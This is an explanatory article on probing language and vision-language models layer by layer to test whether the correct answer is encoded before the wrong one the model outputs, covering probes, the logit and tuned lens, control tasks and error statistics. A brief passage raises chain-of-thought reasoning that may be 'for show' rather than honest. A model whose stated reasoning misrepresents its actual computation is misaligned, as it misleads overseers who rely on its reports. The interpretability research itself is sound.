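# How a model can encode the correct answer in earlier layers than the answer it gives

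## Layers, tokens and two meanings of "before"

A language model continues a text one small piece at a time. To produce each piece, it computes a long series of intermediate vectors, called hidden states. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recover information from these vectors. Sometimes a probe recovers the correct answer to a question that the model goes on to get wrong. In some experiments, the correct answer is easiest to recover from the middle of the computation, and the model's wrong answer becomes easiest to recover only near the end.

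A three-legged ostrich is a useful example because vision language models usually miscount the legs on birds like it. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) had an image generator add one leg to familiar animals, checked the pictures by hand, and asked five leading models of the time how many legs each animal had. The models made no mistakes on unaltered pictures, but were right about 1% of the time on birds with a third leg. Across all the altered pictures, which also included logos, flags and chessboards, about three quarters of the answers were correct for the familiar version instead. *CounterCount* (2026) found the same error in newer tests with a different set of pictures. Its 16 models averaged 91.6% on ordinary images and 49.5% on altered ones, and most of their mistakes were the familiar count.

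Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, studied Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model from Alibaba that answers "2" whether the ostrich has two legs or three. They trained a separate probe for each of the model's 36 layers on ordinary photographs whose contents the model had counted correctly, then ran the probes on the altered pictures. In about half the cases where the model wrongly gave the familiar number, a probe at some middle layer gave the true count a probability above 50%, but by the last layers the familiar number had replaced it.

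How these models produce text determines what "before" could mean in the claim that the model encoded the correct answer, three legs, before it answered two.

### How a model produces one token

The pieces of text are tokens, which can be words, fragments of words or, in some models, single digits. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and starts by replacing each token in the prompt with a vector. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, which nostalgebraist (2020) uses as an example in the blog post *interpreting GPT*, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and passes vectors of 1,600 numbers each through 48 layers.

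Every layer has two parts. An attention block moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector at the word "legs" can pick up something from the vector at "animal". An MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) then works on each position separately. In the Qwen model that Zhou and colleagues studied, one layer computes

*y* = *x* + Attention(norm(*x*))

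*z* = *y* + MLP(norm(*y*))

where *x* stands for the vectors that enter the layer, one per position, *z* for the vectors that leave it, and "norm" for a step that rescales a vector to a standard size.

The plus signs mean that each block adds its output to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. The vector at any position is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and point out that information a layer has added stays in the stream unless a later layer actively removes it. A hidden state is the value of the stream at a given position after a given layer, and a probe takes it as input.

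The model turns a vector back into tokens only at the very end. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, write this last step, the readout, as

logits = *W* · norm(*h*)

where *h* is the hidden state after the last layer at the last position, and *W*, the unembedding matrix, has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, its logit. A standard function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The program then picks a token, either the one with the highest score ("greedy" decoding) or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the longer text through the same layers to get the next one.

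When the prompt includes a picture, a separate network first turns the picture into vectors, which occupy positions ahead of the question as if they were tokens. LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, another model Zhou and colleagues tested, uses 2,928 positions for one of their pictures. The final position in the prompt matters most here, because the model computes the first token of the answer from the hidden state there after the last layer. Zhou and colleagues placed their probes at this position. In experiments on sums such as "327+471=", the corresponding position is the equals sign.

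### Layer order and token order

A model therefore has two sequences of steps. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026) compare memory research in brains and in language models. They warn against confusing the two sequences, because early and late layers are steps within one prediction, while earlier and later tokens are stages in the growth of a text.

A grid with one column per token and one row per layer helps to keep the two meanings apart. Each cell is one hidden state. Layer order runs up a column, and token order runs across the columns. A 36-layer model that writes a 500-token reply fills 18,000 cells. In the ostrich example, the whole reply is the token "2", so it adds only one column to those for the picture and the rest of the question.

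When generating text, a model runs all its layers for one token before it starts on the next. The hidden state at layer 30 for the tenth token therefore exists before the one at layer 3 for the eleventh, so a layer is "early" only relative to other layers at the same token. Attention in layer 3 can use only the hidden states that entered layer 3 at previous positions. The last layer's output at the tenth token can thus influence layer 3 at the eleventh only through the token the model wrote.

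"The model knew before it said so" can be a statement about layers, meaning that a probe could recover the answer from a hidden state at an intermediate layer, at the same token position where the final layer produced the reply. The ostrich result must be about layers, because the model wrote nothing before its answer.

The same words can also refer to the order of tokens. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer, so one can ask how early in that text the answer was recoverable. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) plots both layer order and token order for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, probes recovered the final answer from layers 20 to 60. In token order, they did significantly better than chance while the model was still processing the question, before it had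 written any reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder set of science questions, the final answer became decodable much more gradually.

Evidence about token order does not carry over to layer order, or the reverse. Suppose a model settles on an answer at the first word of its reasoning and then writes 300 tokens that don't change it. A study of token order would find that the model settled on its answer long before stating it. Yet within each of those 300 forward passes, the correct answer and the model's own answer might become decodable at the same layer, or in either order. Similarly, in the ostrich example, however early in the layers the number three appears, its position does not show whether the model's written reasoning, if someone asked for it, would be honest or for show.

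Some studies of token order identify the moment of decision without examining layers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, had a small Qwen model answer simple yes-or-no questions about sums, with a few lines of working first. At every token before the verdict, they computed the probabilities the model gave to continuing with "yes" and with "no". The preference for the eventual verdict became stable, on average, 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared in the text. The calculation uses only the model's final output probabilities, so any arrangement of layers that produced the same probabilities would give the same result.

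### Three things that "the answer" can mean

Zhang and colleagues also complain that earlier methods don't distinguish between the correct answer, the answer the model eventually gives, and the model's current preference among the candidate answers. A single arithmetic problem can show how the three differ.

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, three-digit additions such as 652 + 185. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, so the first token of its reply is the hundreds digit. Suppose the model replies 737 instead of the correct sum, 837.

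The correct answer for the first token is 8. This follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on the model.

With greedy decoding, the prompt determines the whole reply, including the output 7. Zhang and colleagues warn that if such a model is stopped halfway through its reply and continues greedily, it will always reach the same answer. This happens because the procedure is deterministic, so it doesn't show when the answer was settled.

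Of the three, only the current preference can change during the run. It is the ranking of the candidate digits at a chosen point, including the gaps between their scores. At the top layer, the model might give 7 a logit of 14.0 and 8 a logit of 13.5, which would make 7 about 1.6 times as likely as 8. If 8 is correct, the selection margin, which is the logit of the correct token minus that of its strongest competitor, would be −0.5. Halfway up the column, the ranking might be reversed, or there might be no clear ranking. The model doesn't output scores at that depth, so any statement about its preference there depends on the method used to extract it.

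A settled preference predicts what the model will say but doesn't show that the answer is correct. In one task, Zhang and colleagues asked the model whether *a* + *b* is greater than *c* + *d*, and it answered correctly 84% of the time. In eight of the incorrect runs, the preference had stabilised on the wrong verdict an average of about 19 tokens before the verdict appeared.

A probe can target either of the two fixed items. For the sum above, a ground-truth probe is trained to predict 8 and an output probe to predict 7, both from the same hidden states. When the model is right, the two targets are the same, so only error trials, where the model is wrong, can distinguish the probes. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a "ground-truth" probe that tracked only the output would still score 90%. Sun and colleagues balanced their 800 sums between right and wrong replies, so such a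 probe would score only about 50% on them.

### The claim in its careful form

The central claim is that, in some models and tasks, ground-truth probes peak at earlier layers than output probes. A probe peaks at the layer where it scores highest on examples it wasn't trained on.

The clearest recent source for this claim is *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026), which compares the two kinds of probe in models that count objects in pictures. The claim covers only some cases because arithmetic looks different. In Sun and colleagues' work on addition, both kinds of probe improve together and level off in the last few layers. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) likewise finds that in Qwen3-4B, the correct digit and the digit the model will write become decodable together.

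El-Shangiti and colleagues describe ground-truth curves that rise early and then stay roughly level. On such a plateau, the peak (the single best layer) can fall almost anywhere by chance, so the layer where the curve first levels off is often more informative. An early peak also does not imply that the correct answer later disappears. In *RepProbe*, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) tested models that miscount repeated movements in video. A simple probe could still recover much of the information about the true count from the last layer's vector, which the readout converts into an answer. They caution that a probe's success does not mean the model uses what the probe finds.

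The claim grew out of work on text models between 2020 and 2023. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's own readout to hidden states from earlier layers and often found a fair guess at the next token well before the final layer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, extracted answers to yes-or-no questions from hidden states without using labels, by searching for a direction that classifies a statement and its negation consistently. Halawi and colleagues studied wrong answers by giving GPT-J prompts full of mislabelled examples. On all but one of their datasets, the model classified texts more accurately when they read its answer from layer 16 than when they let it run to the final layer.

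## How researchers measure when the correct answer and the model's own answer appear

To compare the two answers, researchers train two probes at every layer, a ground-truth probe that predicts the correct answer and an output probe that predicts the model's own answer. Sun and colleagues did this for addition, and El-Shangiti and colleagues later adapted the method to models that count objects in pictures. Addition is easier to follow because the correct result is never in doubt.

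### One pair of probes for each layer

Sun and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B to reply in the form "x+y=z", so the model repeats the two numbers and writes an equals sign before it begins its answer. They recorded the hidden state at the equals sign after each of the model's 26 layers, which gives 26 vectors per sum, all from the same position in the text.

Each sum is also labeled with the hundreds digit of the correct result and the hundreds digit the model wrote. Comparing these digits is enough to detect nearly every mistake. In a run of 319,972 sums, the model got 3,329 wrong, and the hundreds digit was wrong in all but one of these.

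A linear probe computes one score per possible digit from the hidden state *h*:

*s*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ · *h* + *b*ᵢ

Here *w*ᵢ is a list of weights for digit *i*, the same length as *h*, and *b*ᵢ is a single number. The probe multiplies each number in *h* by the corresponding weight, adds up the products, and predicts the digit with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights so that the labelled digit tends to score highest, while the language model stays unchanged. At each layer, the ground-truth probe and the output probe receive the same vectors and differ only in their labels.

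The researchers then score both probes on sums they left out of the training. Scores on the training sums would be uninformative because a hidden state in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers, and a linear classifier with that many weights per digit can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred examples, including a random one. Sun and colleagues trained on 70% of their 800 sums and tested on the other 240.

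The test items also have to be unrelated to the training items. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes hidden states from written-out reasoning, and states from the same chain of reasoning are strongly correlated. It therefore puts all the states from one question in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, a probe could score well just by recognising the question. The split should also be the same at every layer, or one layer might score higher than another only because its test items were easier.

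Plotting each probe's score at every layer gives two curves, one for the correct answer and one for the model's output. If the first curve peaked at layer 15 and the second at layer 24, the correct answer would be easiest to decode nine layers earlier than the model's own answer.

### Why errors decide the comparison

Only error trials separate the two targets, so the fewer errors a model makes, the closer together the two scores must lie. For any one set of predictions,

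(accuracy against the truth) − (accuracy against the output) = *e* · (*t* − *o*)

where *e* is the share of items the model gets wrong, *t* is the share of those errors on which the predictions match the truth, and *o* is the share on which they match the model's output. If *e* is 0.1, and the predictions match the truth on six of the ten errors and the output on three, the gap is 3 points. Even a layer that encoded nothing but the truth would produce a gap of only 10 points.

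Two separately trained probes can also differ on items the model gets right. The correct answer and the model's answer are the same on those items, so the differences can't be used to tell which one a layer encodes.

Models that rarely make errors are therefore harder to study. El-Shangiti and colleagues made four sets of 1,170 pictures each and kept 234 from each set for testing. One of their models, Qwen3-VL-8B, counted correctly 92.31% and 90.60% of the time on two of the sets, which leaves about 18 and 22 errors among the test pictures. Both kinds of probe scored almost perfectly on this model, but mostly because the correct count and the model's count are the same for most pictures. The much smaller InternVL2-1B miscounted between 70% and 76% of the time on the four sets, so its curves are based on far more errors.

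Errors matter in training too. If a "ground-truth" probe's training data includes almost no wrong answers from the model, the probe may learn to predict the model's output rather than the truth, because either one fits the labels. Zhou and colleagues, for example, trained their ostrich probes only on cases where the model counted correctly, so the labels always matched both the true count and the model's answer.

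Gemma 2 2B gets about 98.6% of three-digit sums right, so a random sample of 800 would contain only about 11 mistakes. Sun and colleagues therefore balanced their sample between correct and incorrect answers. The drawback is that errors make up about half of their sample, compared with roughly 1% of the model's answers in ordinary use.

### Reading a layer with the model's own readout

A linear probe has the same form as the model's readout, with one list of weights per possible answer. The difference is that the readout already exists. The logit lens applies it, unchanged, to the hidden state *h*ₗ after an earlier layer *l*:

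LogitLens(*h*ₗ) = *W* · norm(*h*ₗ)

The last hidden state is *h*ₗ plus everything the later layers add. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens amounts to setting those additions to zero. The lens needs no training or labels, and it scores every token in the vocabulary, so a researcher can see whether the correct digit or the model's digit ranks higher at each layer.

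The logit lens can be misleading because later layers do not add zero on average, and the format of the hidden states changes from layer to layer. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues found that the lens's average token probabilities were 4 to 5 bits away from the model's own at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model were only 0.0068 bits apart. In two other models, the lens's top token often repeated the input token in more than half of the layers. An answer that is missing from the logit lens may still be in the hidden state in another format.

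Their remedy, the tuned lens, first translates the hidden state into the format of the last layer:

TunedLens(*h*ₗ) = LogitLens(*A*ₗ*h*ₗ + *b*ₗ)

Each layer has its own matrix *A*ₗ and vector *b*ₗ, trained on ordinary text to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final probabilities. This removed most of the bias and made next-token predictions much better at every depth.

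The tuned lens is thus trained to match the model's output, right or wrong, rather than an answer key. In this it resembles an output probe that covers the whole vocabulary. Belrose and colleagues count this as an advantage because the training does not reward the lens for learning more than the model has. If the lens ranks the correct answer first at a middle layer on an error trial, it is hard to attribute the result to what the lens itself learned, because it was not trained to find correct answers. But its training pulls every layer's reading towards the final output, so it may miss information about the truth that plays no part in the model's prediction and that a ground-truth probe might find.

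A token can also rank high in an early layer because it is a default guess. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to Pythia-6.9B. After the first layer, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most common in English text, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. When the model had to label texts as "positive" or "negative", "positive" ranked higher on average until the last layer. If the model ends up calling a positive text negative, the lens would show the correct answer first and the wrong one later, even though the early "positive" might have had nothing to do with the text. Researchers can test for this with negative texts that the model ends up calling positive. If "positive" is only a default guess, it would rank higher in the early layers for those texts too.

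When a model answers wrongly, whether it seems to have encoded the correct answer depends on the method used to check. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) asked eight models factual questions and examined the cases where the first token of the correct answer scored lower than another token. They called the correct token readable if its best score in the middle layers was higher than the best scores of up to eight decoys, which were answers to other questions of the same kind. The logit lens found it readable in 23% to 42% of the failures, depending on the model. A lens with a learned translation found it readable in 33% to 43%, and a trained probe in 27% to 31%. Although these rates are similar, all three methods found the token readable in only 10% to 16% of the failures, so a claim that a model "had" the correct answer to a particular question is incomplete without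 the name of the method.

Common software returns the last hidden state after the final normalisation, and in an earlier version of the same paper, Ruscio and Thompson normalised it a second time. This mistake is easy to repeat. In a sample of cases, the corrected calculation reproduced the model's own top token 96% to 100% of the time, compared with 16% to 88% for the faulty one. Anyone using a lens can make the same comparison at the last layer, where the lens should return exactly what the model outputs.

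### How uncertain a peak layer is

A probe's accuracy is an estimate from a limited number of test items. For an accuracy *p* on *n* independent items, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

At 80% accuracy on 200 items, the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74.5% to 85.5%. If the next layer scores 83%, its interval overlaps most of the first layer's.

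Overlapping confidence intervals don't show whether two probes differ, because both were tested on the same items. Miller recommends a paired comparison, which takes the difference between the two scores on each item and computes the standard error of the average difference. Suppose the later layer's probe gets 166 items right and the earlier layer's gets 160. If the later probe gets six items right that the earlier one missed, and misses none that the earlier one got right, the difference is 3 points with a standard error of 1.2 points, which is unlikely to be chance. If it instead gains 26 items and loses 20, the difference is still 3 points, but the standard error is 3.4 points, so the two layers can't be distinguished.

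Pairing helps most when the two things being compared tend to succeed on the same items. Wang (2025) calculates in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that, for pairs of language models on a test of 164 programming problems, pairing lowers the smallest difference that counts as significant from about 11 points to about 8. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers share most of their hidden state, and their probes probably agree on most items. Pairing could therefore help more with neighbouring layers than it does with pairs of models.

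Related items make a result less certain, because ten pictures of the same altered animal provide less evidence than ten independent tests. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was about three times as large when the calculation accounted for the grouping of questions by passage.

Picking the best layer adds another source of error. If ten layers all have a true accuracy of 80%, and their scores on 200 test items vary independently by chance, the highest score will average about 84%, and any of the ten layers could produce it. Reporting that score would overstate the layer's accuracy. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the layer on one part of the data and scoring it on another. El-Shangiti and colleagues took the layer with the best held-out score as each probe's peak. If the reported peak score comes from the same held-out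 pictures, it is probably a little too high.

Testing the chosen layer on separate data corrects its score but does not show that the layer stands out from the others. Reporting the range of layers that score nearly as well is more informative on that point than reporting only the best layer. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) gave recordings of English read aloud to Gemma-4-12B, a Google model that takes in raw sound. They trained probes on the input to the first layer and on the output of all 48 layers, using the same five-way split of the data at every layer. For each property, they reported the peak and all the adjoining layers that scored at least 95% as well.

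| What the probe decodes | Peak layer | Layers with at least 95% of the peak score |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch of the voice | 4 | 3–4 |
| Identity of the speaker | 6 | 3–8 |
| Whether the sound is voiced | 7 | 2–13 |
| Recorded gender of the speaker | 8 | 1–33 |
| Which speech sound it is | 11 | 8–11 |

The peaks run from layer 4 to layer 11, but their ranges support only a coarse ordering of stages, which is how Rahul and colleagues describe the sequence. The ranges for pitch and the identity of the speech sound are far enough apart to show that pitch becomes easiest to decode first. The speaker's identity peaks one layer before voicing, but its whole range lies inside the range for voicing. The peak for gender could have landed almost anywhere in the first two thirds of the model. Rahul and colleagues also report the earliest layer within one standard error of the peak, which marks where a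 plateau begins.

The claim about correct answers concerns the distance between two peaks, which neither of Miller's formulas covers. Researchers can estimate the uncertainty of that distance by bootstrapping. They draw a new test set at random from the old one, with some items repeated and others missing, find both peaks again, and repeat this a few thousand times. If the ground-truth peak comes first in nearly every draw, the ordering does not depend on a few items. With only 18 errors in the test set, the draws would differ a lot.

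### Whether a probe finds the answer or works it out

Even a certain peak in probe accuracy doesn't establish whether the model or the probe computed the answer. The hidden state at the equals sign might hold only the two numbers, and the probe might learn to add them. Its high accuracy would then come from the probe's own arithmetic. More generally, Hewitt and Liang (2019) state in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a hidden state that preserves the input.

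Hewitt and Liang (2019) used a control task to measure how much a probe can learn by itself, and tested the method on ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to label each word in a text with its part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be labelled an adverb. Because the labels were random, ELMo's representations could help only by identifying the word, and the probe had to memorise which label went with it. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

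A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP probe, which has a layer of its own between input and output, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points because it was far better at memorising the control. With ten units in its middle layer instead of 1,000, it still scored 97.2% on the real task, and its selectivity rose to 16.6 points.

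The same experiment showed that the choice of measure can change which layer scores higher. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probes use this. An early peak in probe accuracy could have the same cause, since early layers are closer to the input.

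Later work found flaws in the control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control is an artificial memorisation task because it gives a word like "love" only one label, while in real language the word can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reran the control on a model with random weights and found that accuracy dropped substantially. Control accuracy therefore depends on the hidden states as well as the probe, so selectivity doesn't isolate the effect of either.

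Random labels are also a limited control for sums and pictures, because the test items are new. Rahul and colleagues shuffled the labels at random and retrained their probes at every layer, and most of the control scores stayed near chance. This guards against leaks between training and test data, but it can't expose a probe that has learned to add, because no probe can predict random labels for items it hasn't seen. In Hewitt and Liang's version, the same words appear in training and testing, so a powerful probe can score well by memorizing their labels. A closer equivalent for sums would be to train the same probe on something the model doesn't need to compute, such as the hundreds digit of the difference between the two numbers. If the probe succeeded, it would probably be doing the arithmetic itself.

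Another check is to train a classifier on the input text alone, without the language model. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to predict what kinds of capability a user's request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes predicted all three labels correctly 60.45% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for three text-only classifiers. The hidden states evidently contained information that these classifiers could not extract from the text.

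Probes that predict whether a model will be right often fare worse against this kind of baseline. They are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. In *HARISSA* (2026), a classifier given only the question reached 0.74 on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, but 0.53 on medical exam questions. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), simple features of the question together with the model's output probabilities reached 0.681, and the hidden states alone reached 0.683. Adding the hidden states to the simple features raised the score by about 0.05. Such a probe may mostly be detecting how hard a question is.

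*Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a linear probe's failure to find a property shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable at that point. To test whether the model uses a property that a probe does find, researchers have to change the hidden state and observe the output.

### Three-digit sums in Gemma 2 2B

Sun and colleagues ran most of these steps on a single task. They compared four kinds of probe, and the names need some care. What they call a linear probe outputs one number, which they round to the nearest digit. It can work only if the digits lie in order along a line in the hidden state. Their logistic probe is the one with a separate score for each digit, as in the formula above, though without the *b*ᵢ. Their MLP probe has a middle layer of 512 units. The circular probe uses two lists of weights to place the hidden state on a plane, and reads the digit from the angle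 θ, like the hand of a clock with ten hours:

θ = atan2(*w*₁ · *h*, *w*₂ · *h*), digit = 10θ/2π

Of the output probes, which were tested first, the one-number probe failed at every layer. The other three improved with depth and levelled off at about 92% accuracy in the last four or five of the 26 layers. Guessing would score about 12.5%, because the model's answers covered eight hundreds digits equally often. The circular probe did as well as the MLP despite having far fewer weights. This may be because the hidden states arrange the digits in a rough circle. When plotted, the digits were still mixed together at layer 15 but had separated into clusters around the circle by layer 25.

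The ground-truth probes followed nearly the same course as the output probes, improving steadily with depth, and the same three kinds passed 90% accuracy in the deep layers. The model got about half of the sums wrong, so a probe of either type with 90% accuracy overall must be right on at least 80% of the errors, even if it is right on all the other sums. Both the correct digit and the model's wrong one could therefore be decoded from hidden states at the equals sign in at least 60% of the errors.

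The two curves give no evidence that the correct digit appears before the model's own answer. An accuracy of 92% on 240 sums has a standard error of about 1.8 points, which is too large to rank the layers on the plateau or two probes that score 91% and 92%. Probes could decode the correct sum with high accuracy only in the deeper layers, where they decoded the model's own answer equally well. Detectors that predicted whether the model had made a mistake also improved with depth. Their accuracy was near chance (50%) in the early layers, and most passed 90% in the later ones.

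The result held in other settings. Phi-3, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters that splits numbers into tokens differently, gave similar curves. So did tests that mixed addition and subtraction, and tests on sums with numbers of up to five digits. In word problems that Gemma solved by writing out a series of equations, probe accuracy rose sharply between layers 15 and 20, where the output probes reached about 92% and the ground-truth probes between 80% and 90%. The gap was clearer when the model reasoned in free prose and the probes had been trained only on bare sums. At its best layer, the MLP probe recovered the model's digit 85% of the time and the correct digit 69%.

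Sun and colleagues tested whether the probes were doing the addition themselves by training MLP probes at layer 5 to decode the two numbers the model had to add. These probes recovered the individual digits with 88% to 100% accuracy. If a probe could add the numbers encoded in the hidden state, the ground-truth probes should already have produced the correct sum at layer 5, but they did so only at much later layers.

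The hundreds and tens digits of two numbers determine the hundreds digit of their sum in about 95% of random cases, since the last digits rarely matter. At layer 5, the probes decoded these four digits with accuracies of 95%, 88%, 98% and nearly 100%. If their mistakes were independent, all four would be right about 82% of the time. A probe that could add would therefore have predicted the sum's hundreds digit with roughly 80% accuracy at layer 5, far above guessing.

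The control does not rule out that the probe does part of the addition itself when it returns 8 for a sum that the model answers with 737. The digits may be present at layer 5 in a form that a probe with 560 training examples can copy but not add. Later layers might arrange the same information so that only a small step remains, and the probe might learn to take that step. Sun and colleagues think it more likely that the hidden state holds partial, noisy information about the result than that the probes recover a clean copy of the correct answer. In their view, the probes learn to refine this information, and the model may fail to decode it fully through its own readout.

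## Evidence from models that answer questions about images and sound

In three-digit addition, the correct digit and the digit the model writes become decodable at around the same layer. But when El-Shangiti and colleagues made the same comparison in models that count objects in pictures, probes for the correct count stopped improving at earlier layers, while probes for the model's output scored best near the end of the model. Most other experiments on images and sound are less direct, because they look for the correct answer when a model is wrong but don't train a second probe for the answer it gave.

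### Two probes for the number of shapes

The pictures show one to nine circles, squares or triangles on a white background, with no overlaps. El-Shangiti and colleagues made four sets, which differ in whether the objects in a picture share a colour and whether they share a shape. Each count is equally common. For more realistic images, they added photographs with nine objects or fewer from the CountBench collection.

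They tested two models from the InternVL2 family, with about 1 and 4 billion parameters, and two from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family, with about 2 and 8 billion. The probes took the hidden state at the last position of the prompt as input and were of the same four types as in the addition study. They trained each type at every layer, for both targets, with three random seeds. They scored the probes by F1, which combines how often a probe is right when it predicts a given count with the share of pictures with that count that it finds.

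The probe that outputs a single number worked badly, especially in later layers. The other three types generally passed 80% F1 for both targets, except on InternVL2-1B, where the output probes stayed at around 60–65% throughout. Averaged across the models, the ground-truth curves levelled off early, while the output curves peaked near the final layers. El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that the models encode the correct count well before they settle on an answer.

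They also report that ground-truth probes on the vision encoder get worse after the middle layers in the Qwen3-VL models but not in InternVL2. The vision encoder processes the picture before the language model begins to work on an answer, so this decline isn't evidence that the language model loses the correct count while working out its answer.

Another experiment suggests that the language-model layers behave differently. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) probed several models, including Qwen3-VL, for the number of pedestrians or traffic barrels in a road scene. Accuracy jumped within a few middle layers and then stayed level until the last layer. In Ovis2.5, chance-corrected accuracy rose from 67.6% at layer 12 to about 87.8% at layer 16.

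### How certain the gap is

El-Shangiti and colleagues describe the two peaks without giving layer numbers or a margin of error for the distance between them, so their results don't establish that the peaks are farther apart than the uncertainty in their positions. With 234 test pictures per set, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so several neighboring layers with similar accuracy could easily tie for the best score.

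The average curves also hide how differently the four models contribute, because some miscount far more pictures than others:

| Model | Share miscounted, across the four sets | Approximate errors per 234 test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 70–76% | 164–179 |
| InternVL2-4B | 57–65% | 133–153 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 28–39% | 66–90 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8–33% | 18–77 |

InternVL2-1B makes the most errors, but its output curve is too flat to have a clear peak. Qwen3-VL-8B makes very few errors on two of the sets. Most of the evidence for a gap must therefore come from the two models in between and from the two sets where Qwen3-VL-8B makes more errors. Separate curves for those cases, with a bootstrapped interval for the distance between the peaks, would test for the gap much better than the average does.

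The size of the gap also varies. El-Shangiti and colleagues plot the distance between the two best layers for many pairs of probes, and for some pairs it is small. The plot uses the absolute distance, so it doesn't show which probe peaked first. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026), which includes similar layer-by-layer curves for vision language models, calls picking a peak from them exploratory.

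The difference in shape between the two average curves is probably more reliable than any particular number of layers. Each curve averages 48 combinations of model, picture set and random seed, so chance alone probably wouldn't make one level off while the other keeps rising.

El-Shangiti and colleagues also tested whether the two probes use the same directions in the hidden state. They reduced each probe's weights to its *k* main directions and computed

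similarity = (ρ₁ + … + ρₖ)/*k*

where each ρ measures how well a direction from one probe lines up with its closest match from the other, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for identical. The scores were close to 0 for the MLP and circular probes and higher, though still limited, for the linear ones. They were low even when the two best layers were close together. This might mean that the model stores the correct count and its own answer separately. However, two MLP probes trained on the same target from different random seeds might also use different directions, and a comparison of that kind would show how low a score has to be to count as a real difference.

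### Changing the count

To test whether the model uses the directions the probes found, El-Shangiti and colleagues altered the hidden states of InternVL2-1B. At the layer where the logistic ground-truth probe performed best, they added a vector pointing from the probe's weights for the model's answer to its weights for the correct count. Accuracy rose from about 27% to about 46% on the set with mixed colours and shapes, and by 6 to 8 points on two other sets. Adding vectors of the same size in random directions didn't help.

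The experiment shows that the probe's directions can influence the answer, but it doesn't show that the model already held the right count, because the researchers needed to know that count to choose the direction. The same method might push the model towards a wrong count just as easily.

The proposed correction doesn't need the true count. An additional probe, the error detector, estimates the probability that the model has miscounted. If that probability is 50% or more, the program prompts the model again with its previous answer, a statement that this answer is definitely wrong, and a request for the correct count. Across the four sets of shapes, this raised accuracy by an average of 5.3 percentage points. The largest gain was 15.6 points, for InternVL2-4B on mixed colours and shapes, where accuracy rose from 34.6% to 50.2%.

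Challenging every answer, without the detector, raised accuracy on that set slightly more, to 50.9%. Averaged over all four models, it raised accuracy by 3.4 points, less than with the detector, and nearly all of that difference came from InternVL2-1B. For the other three models, the average gain was 4.7 points with the detector and 4.3 without it.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from a count the model had encoded. On three of the four sets, InternVL2-1B corrected about 8% to 11% of the mistakes that the detector caught, less than the 12.5% expected from choosing at random among the other eight counts. In this model, the gain seems to come from the detector's choice of which answers to revisit, since a new guess can't make a wrong answer worse. Qwen3-VL-8B corrected between 25% and 61% of its detected mistakes, which is much harder to explain by guessing.

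### Correct answers in the models' mistakes

The altered animals are a sharper test of the idea, because the likely wrong answer is known in advance. When a Qwen2.5-VL model gave the familiar count, Zhou and colleagues checked whether a probe at an intermediate layer gave the true count a probability above 50%. They used only layers where the probe was more than 90% accurate on ordinary photographs. The true count passed this threshold in 49.8% of these cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

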